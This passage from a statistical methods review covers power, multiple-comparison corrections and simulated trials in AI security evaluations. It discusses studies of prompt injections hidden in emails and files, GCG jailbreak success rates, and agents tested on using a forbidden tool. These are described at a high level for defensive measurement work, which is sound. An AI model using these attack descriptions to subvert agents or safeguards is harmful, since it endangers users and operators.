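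The paper's minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 percentage points, mentioned earlier, assumes about 252 trials per group and an uncorrected 5% level. It does not apply to these 18 comparisons, which have about 756 trials per group and use the corrected threshold. From a baseline of 30%, the standard formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 9 points for these comparisons. With 252 trials per group and the corrected threshold, it would be between 16 and 17 points.

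These figures and the paper's test both assume independent trials, but the 756 trials for each model and type of instruction come from only 42 scenarios. Each scenario appears 18 times, in two wordings and under three monitoring settings, with three repeats of each combination. To check how much the repeats matter, the researchers kept one random run per configuration. Across 100 such random selections, 13 of the 16 results held, including all six comparisons of neutral with safety instructions.

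That check removes the repeats but keeps the different wordings of each scenario. The largest effect was in GPT-5.2, where safety instructions raised the rate of safe behaviour from 31% to 73%. This rise would pass the corrected threshold in an unpaired test even if all 18 trials of a scenario always had the same outcome. But DeepSeek V3.2's rise from 21% to 38% would fail in the same kind of test if the intra-cluster correlation exceeded about 0.29, though a paired analysis might still detect it.

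### What a correction costs

A stricter threshold requires more trials. For 18 comparisons, the factor 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 2.99. The table shows the effect on the invented experiment, assuming independent trials and two separate samples.

| Comparisons | Bonferroni threshold | Trials per arm for 80% power | Power with 294 trials per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 294 | 80% |
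| 6 | 0.0083 | 453 | 56% |
| 18 | 0.0028 | 550 | 42% |
| 108 | 0.00046 | 706 | 24% |

The last row matches Leong's study of attacks on agents' memory, which corrected 108 comparisons with Holm's method. The required number of trials grows slowly with the number of comparisons, rising by less than a third from 18 to 108. But a team that plans for one comparison and then reports 18 will miss a real drop of 10 points more than half the time. In the best case for a paired design, where the defence stops attacks and lets no new ones through, correcting for 18 comparisons raises the number of cases needed from 77 to about 144.

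### How the corrections perform in simulations

Arawjo simulated comparisons among 3 to 20 systems on the same test items (3 to 190 pairwise tests) and repeated the comparisons on real benchmark results with 3 or 5 systems. Power here is the share of data sets in which the truly best system differs significantly from every other system. The table covers results scored as pass or fail.

| Correction | Family-wise error, artificial data | Power, artificial data | Family-wise error, real data | Power, real data |
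|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| Friedman-Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

Juliet Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between hypotheses. If systems A, B and C are compared in pairs and A truly differs from B, then C can equal at most one of them. Once the first test finds a difference, the other two can therefore each be run at the full 5% level. The Romano-Wolf and Westfall-Young methods resample the data to estimate how the tests vary together, and set looser thresholds when the tests are strongly related. The Friedman-Nemenyi test, an older standard for comparing machine learning systems,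 compares their ranks and loses most of its power on pass-or-fail scores.

Apart from Friedman-Nemenyi, the methods that control the family-wise error rate differ in power by only a few percentage points. Much of the gap between the allowed and actual error rates comes from the underlying test rather than the correction. With 15 items, a pass-or-fail comparison has few possible p-values, and Bonferroni's actual error rate was 0.2%, compared with 3.8% for 1,000 items.

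Benjamini-Hochberg's low error rate in the table is misleading, because when some effects are real, the method can produce at least one false positive in far more than 5% of studies. Bonferroni and Holm have identical error rates in the table, as happens when no real differences exist, in which case the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Arawjo includes Benjamini-Hochberg only for reference.

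Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. However, if any system has fewer than five instances of its rarer outcome, such as four successful attacks in 100 trials, Romano-Wolf can produce too many false positives, and Shaffer is safer for all the comparisons. This will often happen in security experiments, because a good defence leaves few successful attacks.

### When few runs rule out significance

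Some experiments are too small for any result to survive a correction. Suppose a team pairs eight defended runs with eight undefended ones and applies the sign-flip test to the eight differences. The differences have 2^8, or 256, possible combinations of signs. Even if all eight differences favour the defence, the observed combination and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/256, or 0.0078.

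If six such tests form a family, Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, giving 0.047, which is just significant. With a seventh test, the corrected value is 0.055, and no test in the family is significant, even for a defence that stopped every attack in every run.

For m comparisons, the number of matched runs n must satisfy:

2 / 2^n ≤ 0.05 / m

One comparison needs at least six runs to reach significance, 18 comparisons need ten and 108 need 13. With these minimums, every run must point in the same direction. Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict when several tests reach the lowest possible p-value together. With eight runs and 18 comparisons, three tests with p-values of 0.0078 would all pass.

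The exact McNemar test also has a smallest possible p-value, which depends on the number of cases whose outcome changed. If a defence stops ten attacks and lets no new one through, the p-value is 0.00195, which is still significant after correction for 18 tests. If it stops nine, the p-value is 0.0039, which is not significant after the same correction.

Using random rearrangements of the data instead of all possible ones sets another lower limit on the p-value. With 999 random rearrangements, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000. That is small enough for 18 comparisons but not for 108, which would need at least 2,159 rearrangements. Unlike the limit set by the number of runs, this one can be removed with more computing time.

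### A verdict that changed with the random seed

Corrected bootstrap intervals have a similar problem, because their ends lie in the extreme tails of the resampled results. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) compared statistical models that forecast how opinions spread among agents controlled by language models. The study fixed 28 comparisons before collecting its final data and used 100,000 bootstrap draws for each interval. An ordinary 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the draws, or 2,500, beyond each end. A Bonferroni-style correction for 28 comparisons reduces that to 2,500 / 28, or about 89 draws.

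One corrected interval for a difference in forecasting error had a lower bound of 0.00001372, just above zero, so the difference counted as significant. Itkin repeated the calculation on the same data with ten new random seeds, and the interval included zero in eight of the ten repetitions. A second comparison, originally non-significant, became significant under three of the seeds. The other 26 comparisons did not change in significance.

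Itkin kept the original interval in the results but does not treat that difference as a reliable advantage. Getting 2,500 draws beyond each corrected end would take 2.8 million draws, which is feasible because they require no new responses from a language model. More draws would determine the result of the calculation more precisely for these data, but would not make up for the small sample. The study resampled only 24 opinion statements, so the extreme tail of the resampled distribution only roughly indicates what new statements would show.

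### Which tests belong to one family?

Researchers must decide how many tests to correct for, and there is no purely statistical rule for choosing that number. In the encryption study by Elsayed and colleagues, which used four types of prompt, this choice determines whether one result is significant. The difference between the prompt that listed requirements and the one that asked for reasoning first has a p-value of about 0.011. It is significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons with the reasoning prompt, which sets the threshold at 0.0167, but not after a correction for all six pairs of prompts, which sets it at 0.0083.

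Itkin reports a similar case in which, for one model, information about neighbours' opinions improved the forecasts of individual agents. The corrected interval for this improvement excluded zero when the correction covered a family of four primary outcomes, but included zero when it covered a family of 24.

Some researchers reject routine correction. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that it rests on the assumption that chance explains everything in the data until proven otherwise. Rothman saw no reason to start from this assumption, because science assumes that nature follows regular laws. Correction also makes researchers miss real effects, which he considered worse than following some leads that turn out to be wrong.

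Thomas Perneger added two objections in the *British Medical Journal* in 1998. One is that the correction tests whether all the effects are absent at once, which is not what researchers want to know. Perneger compared this to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. The other is that the meaning of a result should not depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. In *Mind the GAP*, for example, the p-value of 0.007 for Claude misses the corrected threshold because the study also tested five other models. With only Claude's three comparisons, the threshold would have been 0.0167 and the same data would have passed. Perneger proposed that researchers instead describe which tests they ran and why.

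Perneger's first objection does not hold against Bonferroni or Holm. Both limit the chance of any false positive, regardless of which tested effects are real, and both show which results pass. In reply to Perneger, Ralf Bender and Stefan Lange accepted that Bonferroni is often too conservative but recommended better procedures such as Holm's. They later argued that researchers should correct when they aim to confirm several claims at once, but can skip correction in exploratory studies if they label their findings as leads that need confirmation.

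Sander Greenland and James Robins had answered Rothman in 1991 with a different remedy, adjusting the estimates themselves. Their method pulls each result towards the group average, and pulls uncertain results more strongly, much as the hierarchical models described earlier do. For the 18 useless defences, it would move the lucky 22% most of the way back to 30%. Bonferroni changes only the threshold, so it leaves the exaggerated estimate as it was.

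Rothman's argument is strongest where real effects are common and weak where researchers search through many candidates that mostly have no effect, as they do in much security research. A team that tries hundreds of attack prompts and reports the best one has to correct for the number it tried.

A practical way to define the family is to group the tests whose false positives would make the same claim wrong. If a paper states that at least one of 18 defences works, a false positive in any of the 18 tests could produce that statement, so all 18 belong to one family. If a company must decide whether to install one particular defence, the tests of the other 17 are irrelevant, provided the company did not choose this one because of its result. A claim that a defence works against all six types of attack needs no correction if all six tests have to be significant. If the defence fails against one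 type, the paper can make the claim only if the test for that type gives a false positive, and the chance of this is at most 5%.

### Studies that did not correct

Jittham did not apply a Bonferroni correction, on the grounds that the main hypothesis had a single pooled test, the tests of individual models were exploratory, and the paper reports effect sizes and confidence intervals throughout.

The first reason is sound in principle, because a single planned test needs no correction. But the pooled test treats its 1,200 judgements per condition as independent, although all six models judged the same 200 reviews. The paper also reports an average rise of 12.8 points, but the six rises it lists average 11.2.

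The third reason does not remove the need for a correction. Six independent 95% intervals all contain their true values in only 74% of studies. When all the intervals should contain their true values at once, Arawjo recommends a method by Zbyněk Šidák, which raises the confidence level of each interval. With six comparisons, that level is 0.95^(1/6), or 99.1%.

Jittham's second reason is reasonable as long as readers treat the individual results as leads to test further. *Mind the GAP* also leaves the p-values of its secondary analyses uncorrected. One of these analyses tested whether naming the forbidden tool in the request changed each model's behaviour. The effect was significant only for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.018). If the wording made no difference to any of the six models and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 10%. The result justifies a new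 experiment on GPT-5.2, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 differs from the other models.

### Correcting twice and choosing the family afterwards

Researchers can also correct too much. Some programs, including Arawjo's, report p-values that they have already adjusted. A researcher who compares such a value with 0.0028 instead of 0.05 corrects for 18 comparisons twice, which lowers the real threshold to 0.05 / 324, or about 0.00015. The invented experiment would then need about 800 trials per arm instead of 550. A paper should state whether its p-values are adjusted. It is legitimate to correct for both several comparisons and several looks at the data, because each creates its own chances of a false positive.

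Choosing the family of comparisons after seeing the results defeats the purpose of the correction. In *Mind the GAP*, one could treat the six comparisons of neutral with tool-encouraging instructions as a separate family, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083. Claude's result would then be significant, but Kimi's still would not. Both groupings are defensible, so researchers should write down their comparisons before they collect data. Itkin did this for the 28 comparisons of the final experiment. The families of 4 and 24 were added later, and the paper presents them as sensitivity checks. Publishing every uncorrected p-value also helps, because readers can then apply the correction that fits their own question.

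### Why no correction repairs dependent trials

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections work even when tests are dependent, but each p-value must be valid before correction. In the invented experiment, pooling all 500 trials per arm gives a p-value of 0.0003, which is still significant after correction for 108 comparisons. Allowing for an intra-cluster correlation of 0.6 gives a p-value of 0.048, which would not be significant after correction for just two.

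Pooling runs also undermines the correction's limit on false positives across the whole family of tests. With five runs per case and that correlation, a test that ignores the dependence and uses the threshold of 0.0028 has an actual false-positive rate of about 10%. Across 18 independent tests of useless defences, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 86%, even though the paper could truthfully report a Bonferroni correction. Nor does a correction fix counting errors, such as the crashed runs that Bounite and Iklassov found recorded as secure. It works only if each comparison is analysed correctly.

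## What do confidence intervals from simulated trials leave out?

A confidence interval from simulated trials reflects only the variation inside the simulation. If a program draws each attack's outcome from an assumed probability, the interval shows how much the draws vary, but not whether the assumption is right. Extra draws narrow the interval without adding information about the real system.

Security researchers use the word "simulation" for at least three kinds of trial, and the intervals leave out something different in each.

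| Kind of simulated trial | Example | What the interval can cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program draws the outcome from an assumed probability | A filter stops each injection with a probability of 90% | The random draws | Whether the real filter stops 90% |
| A real model acts in a mock environment | An agent reads invented emails, and its replies go nowhere | The model's varying output and the choice of cases | Faults in the test software and differences from a real mailbox |
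| A model plays a human user or victim | A model decides whether an invented employee clicks a link | Variation between the invented people | Differences between the model and real people |

### More draws around the same assumption

Suppose a team tries 20 real attacks against a new defence, which stops 18 of them. To estimate the damage over a year, the team writes a simulation in which the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each attack. If it stops 9,000 of 10,000 simulated attacks, the 95% interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%. The 20 real tests give a much wider interval, from 68% to 99% by the Clopper-Pearson method.

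The narrow interval measures Monte Carlo error, the part of a simulation's uncertainty that comes from the finite number of draws. Each draw scores one with probability q and zero otherwise, so its variance is q × (1 − q). Averaging M independent draws divides that variance by M, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

Monte Carlo standard error = √(q × (1 − q) / M)

The Wald interval uses the same formula for simulated trials as for real ones, which measure q, an unknown property of the defence. But in the simulation the team set q itself, so the draws can only return the value it chose.

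| Simulated attacks | Monte Carlo standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84.1% to 95.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 89.4% to 90.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 points | 89.94% to 90.06% |

A defence with a true success rate of only 75% would stop at least 18 of 20 attacks in about 9% of 20-attack tests. The real data are therefore consistent with a 75% rate, but the confidence interval from 10,000 simulated draws excludes it.

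The two kinds of uncertainty combine like other independent errors:

total standard error = √(standard error of the assumption² + Monte Carlo standard error²)

The 20 real tests have a standard error of 6.7 points. Including the error from simulation, the total standard error is 7.3 points with 100 simulated draws and 6.7 with either 10,000 or a million. Only more real tests can reduce it further, and a 95% margin of error of 5 points would take about 140 of them.

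A simulation can account for uncertainty in an assumed probability by varying it. Before each simulated year, the program draws a new stopping rate from the Beta distribution for 18 successes and 2 failures. With 1,000 attacks a year and a fixed stopping rate of 90%, between 81 and 119 attacks get through in 95% of simulated years. When the rate varies, that range widens to roughly 30 to 300.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies this idea to the reliability of agents. It sorts an agent's recorded steps into states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, counts the moves between states, and calculates the chance that the agent finishes its task within a given number of steps. The intervals reflect the limited number of recordings. On seven sets of controlled recordings, curves fitted to one half differed from the results in the other half by at most 5.3 percentage points. This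 supports the fitting method, but the paper leaves tests on raw recordings from two standard agent benchmarks to future work.

### Why simulated differences become significant

Suppose one defence stops 18 of 20 real attacks and a second stops 16 of 20. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.66, so the data provide little evidence that the defences differ. If the team instead assumes rates of 90% and 80% and simulates 10,000 attacks on each defence, the p-value falls below 10⁻⁸⁰. With a million simulated attacks on each, even a difference between 30% and 29.5%, too small to matter to most users, typically gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴.

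*Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* (White, Rassweiler and colleagues, 2014) gives two arguments against such tests. First, the number of runs determines the statistical power, and researchers can make as many runs as they like. Second, researchers already know that the hypothesis of no difference is false, because they programmed the difference themselves.

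Their main example is a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed. Its developers compared three assumptions about how lobsters feed, using about 24,000 simulation results, and got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. After looking at the results, the developers concluded that the choice of assumption made little difference. The reported test statistic supports this conclusion, since it implies that the choice explained only about 0.6% of the variation in the outcome.

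The second part of the argument is slightly too strong. In a complicated simulation, changing a setting may not affect the outcome, or two effects may cancel out. A significance test can then show whether the researchers ran the simulation enough times to detect a difference, but the Monte Carlo standard error shows this more directly.

White and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, then reporting the size of the simulated difference. They accept standard statistical methods for finding which setting contributes most to the variation, as long as researchers ignore the p-values. Tim Morris, Ian White and Michael Crowther, in a 2019 tutorial on testing statistical methods by simulation, advise researchers to describe how the program generates its data and to publish the Monte Carlo standard error of each result. A security paper that follows this advice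 should also give the source of every assumed probability, because readers can't learn the source from the standard error.

### Two simulations with assumed detection rates

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) simulates three invented hospital organisations that run fleets of AI agents. It compares no governance, a simple register of agents, a reduced version of NIST's general risk framework, and UALM, the paper's own five-layer system of controls. Each organisation went through six simulated months 1,000 times under each condition, for a total of 12,000 runs. Every month, the program randomly generated harmful events at assumed rates, including prompt injections with a base probability of 4% per agent.

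UALM performed best on all seven measures, and all 105 comparisons in the study had p-values below 0.001. With 1,000 runs per condition, a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations is typically enough to produce a p-value that low.

Some of the results are close to what the inputs alone imply. The researchers assumed that UALM detects 78% to 92% of events when fully effective, and that its effectiveness rises from 50% in the first month to 97% in the sixth, averaging 78%. Multiplying the assumed detection rates by this average gives 61% to 72%. The simulated rates are 62% to 74%, probably because the fleets grow and more events fall in the later, better-protected months.

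Prakash and colleagues state that all event probabilities, detection rates and adoption curves are assumptions, and they call the results "model-based projections rather than observed performance". They also give more weight to effect sizes than to p-values, because the runs are repeated draws from their own model. Elsewhere, however, they describe the study as an "empirical evaluation" and treat the detection rates as confirmation that several layers work better than one, though the simulation cannot confirm this because it assumes better detection.

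Their sensitivity analyses are more informative than the p-values. When they changed the event rates and the growth of the fleets, UALM still reduced incidents by at least 56% compared with no governance. That is reassuring but unsurprising, since those changes affect every condition. When they assumed that adoption stalls at about three quarters of full effectiveness, the incident rate under UALM rose by about two thirds, from 0.111 to 0.186 per agent per month. UALM's advantage also depends on the detection rates assumed for the competing systems, which neither analysis varied.

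Effect sizes from simulated trials also depend on how much the program's runs vary. UALM took 3.1 days to withdraw a retired agent's credentials, compared with 15.5 days under the reduced NIST framework. The researchers report this as a Cohen's d of 6.06, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation between runs. That standard deviation is only about two days. Real hospitals probably vary more, which would make d smaller even if the average difference stayed at 12 days. The difference in days is therefore easier to interpret.

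*TrustChain-Review* (Naserameri, 2026) simulated a different security problem, in which some reviewers of software changes are malicious or careless. It compared six ways of supervising reviewers, with 30 random seeds and 1,000 reviews per seed. The strictest system, which records evidence on a blockchain, detected 79.0% of malicious reviews, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points between seeds. The study's formula, the mean ± 1.96 × s / √30, gives an interval of 77.7% to 80.3%.

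Random draws alone would produce almost the same variation between seeds. The program makes each review malicious with an assumed probability of 15%, which gives about 150 malicious reviews per seed. If it then detects each one with a probability of 79%, the standard deviation of the detection rate should be √(0.79 × 0.21 / 150), or 3.3 points. For the simplest system, which detected 43.8%, the same calculation gives 4.1 points, and the study reports 4.0. The interval therefore reflects little more than variation from the random number generator and doesn't show how often blockchain records would expose a malicious reviewer in practice.

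Naserameri took some inputs from a collection of 328,340 real code changes, but the collection does not record malicious reviews, the strength of evidence or the cost of supervision. Naserameri acknowledges this, presents the repeated seeds as a check of stability under random conditions, and calls for studies in live or nearly live projects before anyone deploys the system.

It also shows how much results can depend on one setting. A lower-cost version applies strict supervision only to changes whose risk score exceeds a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.44 to 0.54 cut the share of changes under strict supervision from 94% to zero and the average cost from 0.315 to 0.120. At the default threshold of 0.50, the standard deviation of the cost between seeds was only 0.002.

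### Real models in mock environments

In a mock environment, a real model makes every decision, so researchers don't have to assume how it behaves. The confidence interval can reflect variation in the model's output and, with enough separate cases, variation from the choice of cases. It doesn't account for errors in how the test software presents attacks or scores outcomes.

In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) found four faults in one such test suite, which hid prompt injections in emails, files and databases. The first kept 39 of the 43 attacks from reaching the agent. The software inserted an attack only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it ran the trial with default content and gave no warning, so the suite mostly repeated a single attack.

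The scoring rule caused the second fault. It counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's target tool, even if the user's task required that tool. An agent that ignored the injection and correctly queried a database could count as compromised.

The third fault made defences look too strict. All tasks shared one small set of files and emails, so some harmless tasks failed because a file did not exist, and the software counted these failures as tasks wrongly blocked by the defence. It even recorded a high rate of wrongly blocked tasks for the system without a defence, which had nothing to block them. The fourth fault was that the software saved only percentages, so nobody could discover the other three faults from the results.

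Shaw rescored recordings of 258 attack trials to measure the effect of the scoring rule. The attack success rate was 21.7% under the old rule and 1.2% under a rule that also checked what the agent did with the tool. For Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier reported rate was 62.8%, which matches 27 successes in 43 attacks and has a Wilson interval of 48% to 76%. In the repaired suite, none of 43 attacks succeeded, giving an interval of 0% to 8.2%. More runs of the faulty suite would have narrowed the first interval around the wrong rate.

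The fall from 62.8% to zero reflects changes in both the scoring and the attacks that the repaired suite delivered. The old default attack was cruder and may really have worked on the model. Shaw therefore concludes that the reported vulnerability does not appear in a valid test, but does not claim that the model is safe.

Before each run, the repaired software checks that the attack is in place, that the user's task leads the agent to read it, and that the harmless tasks are possible. It also stores every tool call. The checks catch broken trials, but the mock mailbox still lacks the noise and tool errors of a real one, which Shaw lists as a limitation. A team can estimate how much this difference affects the results by running some of the same cases in an isolated copy of its real system and comparing the results case by case.

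### Models in place of human users

Some researchers simulate people as well as software, for example by asking a model to react to a privacy notice as a 34-year-old warehouse supervisor would. They can create thousands of simulated participants for little money, and a confidence interval calculated from the responses will be narrow. The width of that interval doesn't measure how closely the simulated participants resemble real people.

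*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated participants with the published results of 15 studies of real people, using 30 tests built from those studies. The twelve models tested, all released in 2025, had average scores between 50 and 64 out of 100, and larger or newer models did not reliably do better.

The scores for behaviour are less impressive than they look. These tests compare how often participants do something under two conditions, such as revealing sensitive information on a casual website and on a formal one. Under the study's formula, a simulation scores 50 if the condition makes no difference. With the simplest descriptions of the participants, half of the behaviour results scored 51.5 or less, meaning the behaviour was at most about 15% more frequent under one condition than the other. A score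 of 95 requires the behaviour to be 63 times as frequent under one condition as under the other, whatever the size of the effect in real people. A high score therefore shows that the simulated effect has the right direction, but its size may be wrong.

Confidence intervals from simulated trials leave out the choice of participant description, which can change the answer far more than chance does. One question was about whether people shred or burn personal documents before disposal. When the descriptions covered general attitudes to security and privacy, 461 of 759 simulated participants chose the highest rating (Wilson interval 57% to 64%). When the descriptions were tailored to the topic of the test, 754 of 759 chose it (98% to almost 100%).

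Li and colleagues ran no significance tests on their scores. At the low randomness setting they used, repeated runs hardly differed, so they could have made any difference significant by adding runs. This is the same reasoning as in ecology, and it is sound for repeated runs. But they then treat the observed differences in score as the actual differences in performance, which holds only for these 30 tests. Scores vary between tests with a standard deviation of about 27 points, so a model's average over 30 tests has a standard error of about 5 points as an estimate of its average on similar tests.

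Changing the random seed can also miss errors in how a model answers. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) studied simulations in which agents repeatedly report how probable a claim is after seeing their neighbours' reports. If an agent gives a claim a probability of 70%, it should give the opposite claim 30%. The small model Qwen3-4B gave two answers that added up to 118% on average across 2,304 situations from a running simulation.

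The original simulation varied the seeds, networks and orders of updating across 124,416 agent updates, but it always worded each claim the same way, so none of that variation could reveal the problem. Imel and Qi also tried averaging each answer with its counterpart for the opposite claim. This made the answers consistent, but by the final round the averaged answers were more accurate than those from the better of the two wordings for only one of three models.

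### When simulated trials are the right tool

Assumed probabilities are useful for checking a calculation because researchers then know the correct answer. Bowyer and colleagues needed known success rates to find out how often each type of confidence interval contains the true rate. In such studies, Monte Carlo error is the relevant uncertainty. If an interval's true coverage is 95%, a simulation estimates it with a standard error of 1 percentage point using 500 data sets, or 0.5 points using 1,900.

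Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) used simulation in this way in *The 4/δ Bound*, although they call it an empirical campaign. They model a system in which a language model writes a program and other software tries to prove it correct. The work passes through four stages, and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ. The researchers drew 10,000 simulated cases for each of nine values of δ, and the averages closely matched the formula.

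This is a useful check of the mathematics. The paper also contains a second expression for the same average, (4 − 3δ)/δ, which predicts 5 attempts instead of 8 when δ is 0.5. The draws clearly support 8. They cannot show that real attempts succeed independently at a constant rate, because independence and a constant rate are built into the simulation. If δ were 0.9 for half of all programs and 0.1 for the other half, the average δ would still be 0.5, but the average number of attempts would be about 22.

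Simulation can also help identify which assumptions matter. In the power simulations by Pfründer and colleagues, reducing the assumed effect by a quarter lowered power by 17 points, while the Monte Carlo standard error at the full effect was only about half a point.

The same approach can settle some decisions without more data. If the defence that stopped 18 of 20 attacks is worth using as long as it stops at least 60%, it is worth using at every rate from 68% to 99%. If it has to stop at least 80%, the decision depends on where in that range the true rate lies, and the team needs more real tests.

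The most direct check compares simulated results with real ones. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) used language model agents to simulate a technology forum on the website Voat. They compared 30 runs of 30 days each with 30 separate 30-day periods on the real forum.

| Average per 30 days | Simulation, 99% interval | Real forum, 99% interval |
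|---|---|---|
| New threads | 577 to 610 | 495 to 642 |
| Different users | 595 to 625 | 505 to 677 |
| Comments | 880 to 927 | 601 to 865 |

The numbers of threads and users are close partly because the researchers set the simulated population's growth and activity using data from the same forum. The overlapping intervals also don't rule out a real difference. The simulation matched the forum less well on results that the researchers had set less directly. In the simulation, 20% of the largest group of users belonged to its tightly connected core, compared with 5% on the real forum. Simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were less toxic than real ones. Averaging toxicity over all posts and comments would have hidden part of this mismatch.

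The real intervals are also about five times as wide as the simulated ones, although both come from 30 periods. The standard deviation in the number of users was about 170 between real periods and 30 between simulated runs. A security team that plans from simulated months of attacks may likewise underestimate how much real months differ, even if its simulation gets the average right.

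## What do papers, laboratories and standards bodies report?

Most papers that introduce language model benchmarks report scores without any measure of uncertainty. In the one large review that checked for this, only 16% of papers used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test. Laboratories often publish percentages without the counts behind them. Conferences ask for error bars in their checklists, but authors can leave them out if they give a reason.

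### Reviews of published work

The 16% figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). They searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A language model screened those that mentioned benchmarks, and 29 experts then selected and coded 445. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks tested alignment, meaning whether models behave as intended, so the 16% figure could differ for security papers.

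The experts also disagreed fairly often. Two of them coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.52 over 30 questions. For a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing on about 76% of papers. The 16% figure is therefore less certain than its sample size suggests, but it would have to be far too low for most papers to have reported uncertainty.

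Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. They add that benchmarks typically give these rates without confidence intervals, but the 79% figure describes only the type of score. Good statistics are possible with pass-or-fail rates, since every interval described earlier was designed for them.

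*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), the best-known review in security, covers all 72 papers centred on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 38 study the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest use models for tasks such as finding software flaws. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper independently and resolved their differences by discussion. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present.

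The nine pitfalls include test data that leaked into a model's training, inputs cut off because they were too long, and unclear model versions. None concerns sample size, intervals or significance tests. Having at least one of the nine is also less serious than it sounds, because if each pitfall occurred independently in 20% of papers, 87% would have at least one.

In a case study by Evertz and colleagues, resistance to jailbreaks changed with the model's exact version and with quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Two papers that name the same model without specifying these details can therefore test different systems and get different attack success rates, and neither paper's confidence interval accounts for that difference.

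In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) asked whether a reader could work out from each paper what the researchers had run. One auditor scored each paper from 0 to 1 on five items: the benchmark version, the software around the model, the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or programming benchmarks averaged 0.66.

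The agent papers averaged 0.44 on the software item, which applies only to agents. This is above their overall average, so the audit's suggestion that this item pulls the average down is wrong. Their lower average comes from the items on benchmark version, failures and, above all, cost, which none of the eight papers disclosed. The audit checks whether a paper states the number of attempts per task, but not whether it reports confidence intervals, statistical power or corrections for multiple comparisons, so a paper without any statistics could get full marks.

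Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that safety researchers rarely report uncertainty, although common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and some papers use subsets of 40 or 50. For 75 successes in 150 prompts, they calculate a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. They argue from examples and their own experiments rather than from a count of papers.

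In one experiment, they ran the jailbreak GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with small differences in the software, such as the template that formats the conversation or the filter for unusable characters. With a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on these choices, any of which a careful researcher might make. That spread is about as wide as the 95% interval for a rate of 77% measured on 150 prompts. Some of the spread may be chance, but two papers with correct intervals could still disagree because of such details.

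### What individual security papers report

When a result has no confidence interval, readers may not be able to tell whether a small effect is just variation between runs. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) gives the example of Agent Security Bench, a widely used benchmark for attacks on agents. The benchmark's paper reports 39 effects of three defences on thirteen models, each as a single value without repeated runs or a measure of variance. The median effect is 2.75 percentage points, and 32 of the 39 are no larger than 5 points. When Bounite and Iklassov tested other models, changing only the hash seed moved an agent's attack success rate by up to 5 points.

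Detecting a drop of 2.75 percentage points from a baseline of 30% with 80% power takes about 4,240 independent trials per arm in an unpaired comparison. Pairing could reduce that to 284 cases if the defence let no new attack through. But with no defence involved, 14.2% of the verdicts for Llama 3.1 8B changed on average between two hash seeds. If as many verdicts change between the arms, a paired test needs about 1,470 cases, while the part of the benchmark that Bounite and Iklassov studied in depth has 400.

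Failure to report variation between runs seems to be common in agent security. Bounite and Iklassov cite *Attack Success Rate Is Not a Number* (2026), in which Pathade, Pawar and Patil found that most papers report neither variance nor repeated runs, and that single runs can rank defences wrongly.

Some papers report intervals but leave out other parts of the analysis. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 250 trials each. It gives 95% intervals and finds significant differences between 14 of the 21 pairs of models. It does not correct for multiple comparisons because the study was exploratory. If no models differed, 21 tests would produce about one false positive on average, so most of the 14 differences are probably real. At least two would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, since their p-values are below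 0.001 and the corrected threshold is 0.0024.

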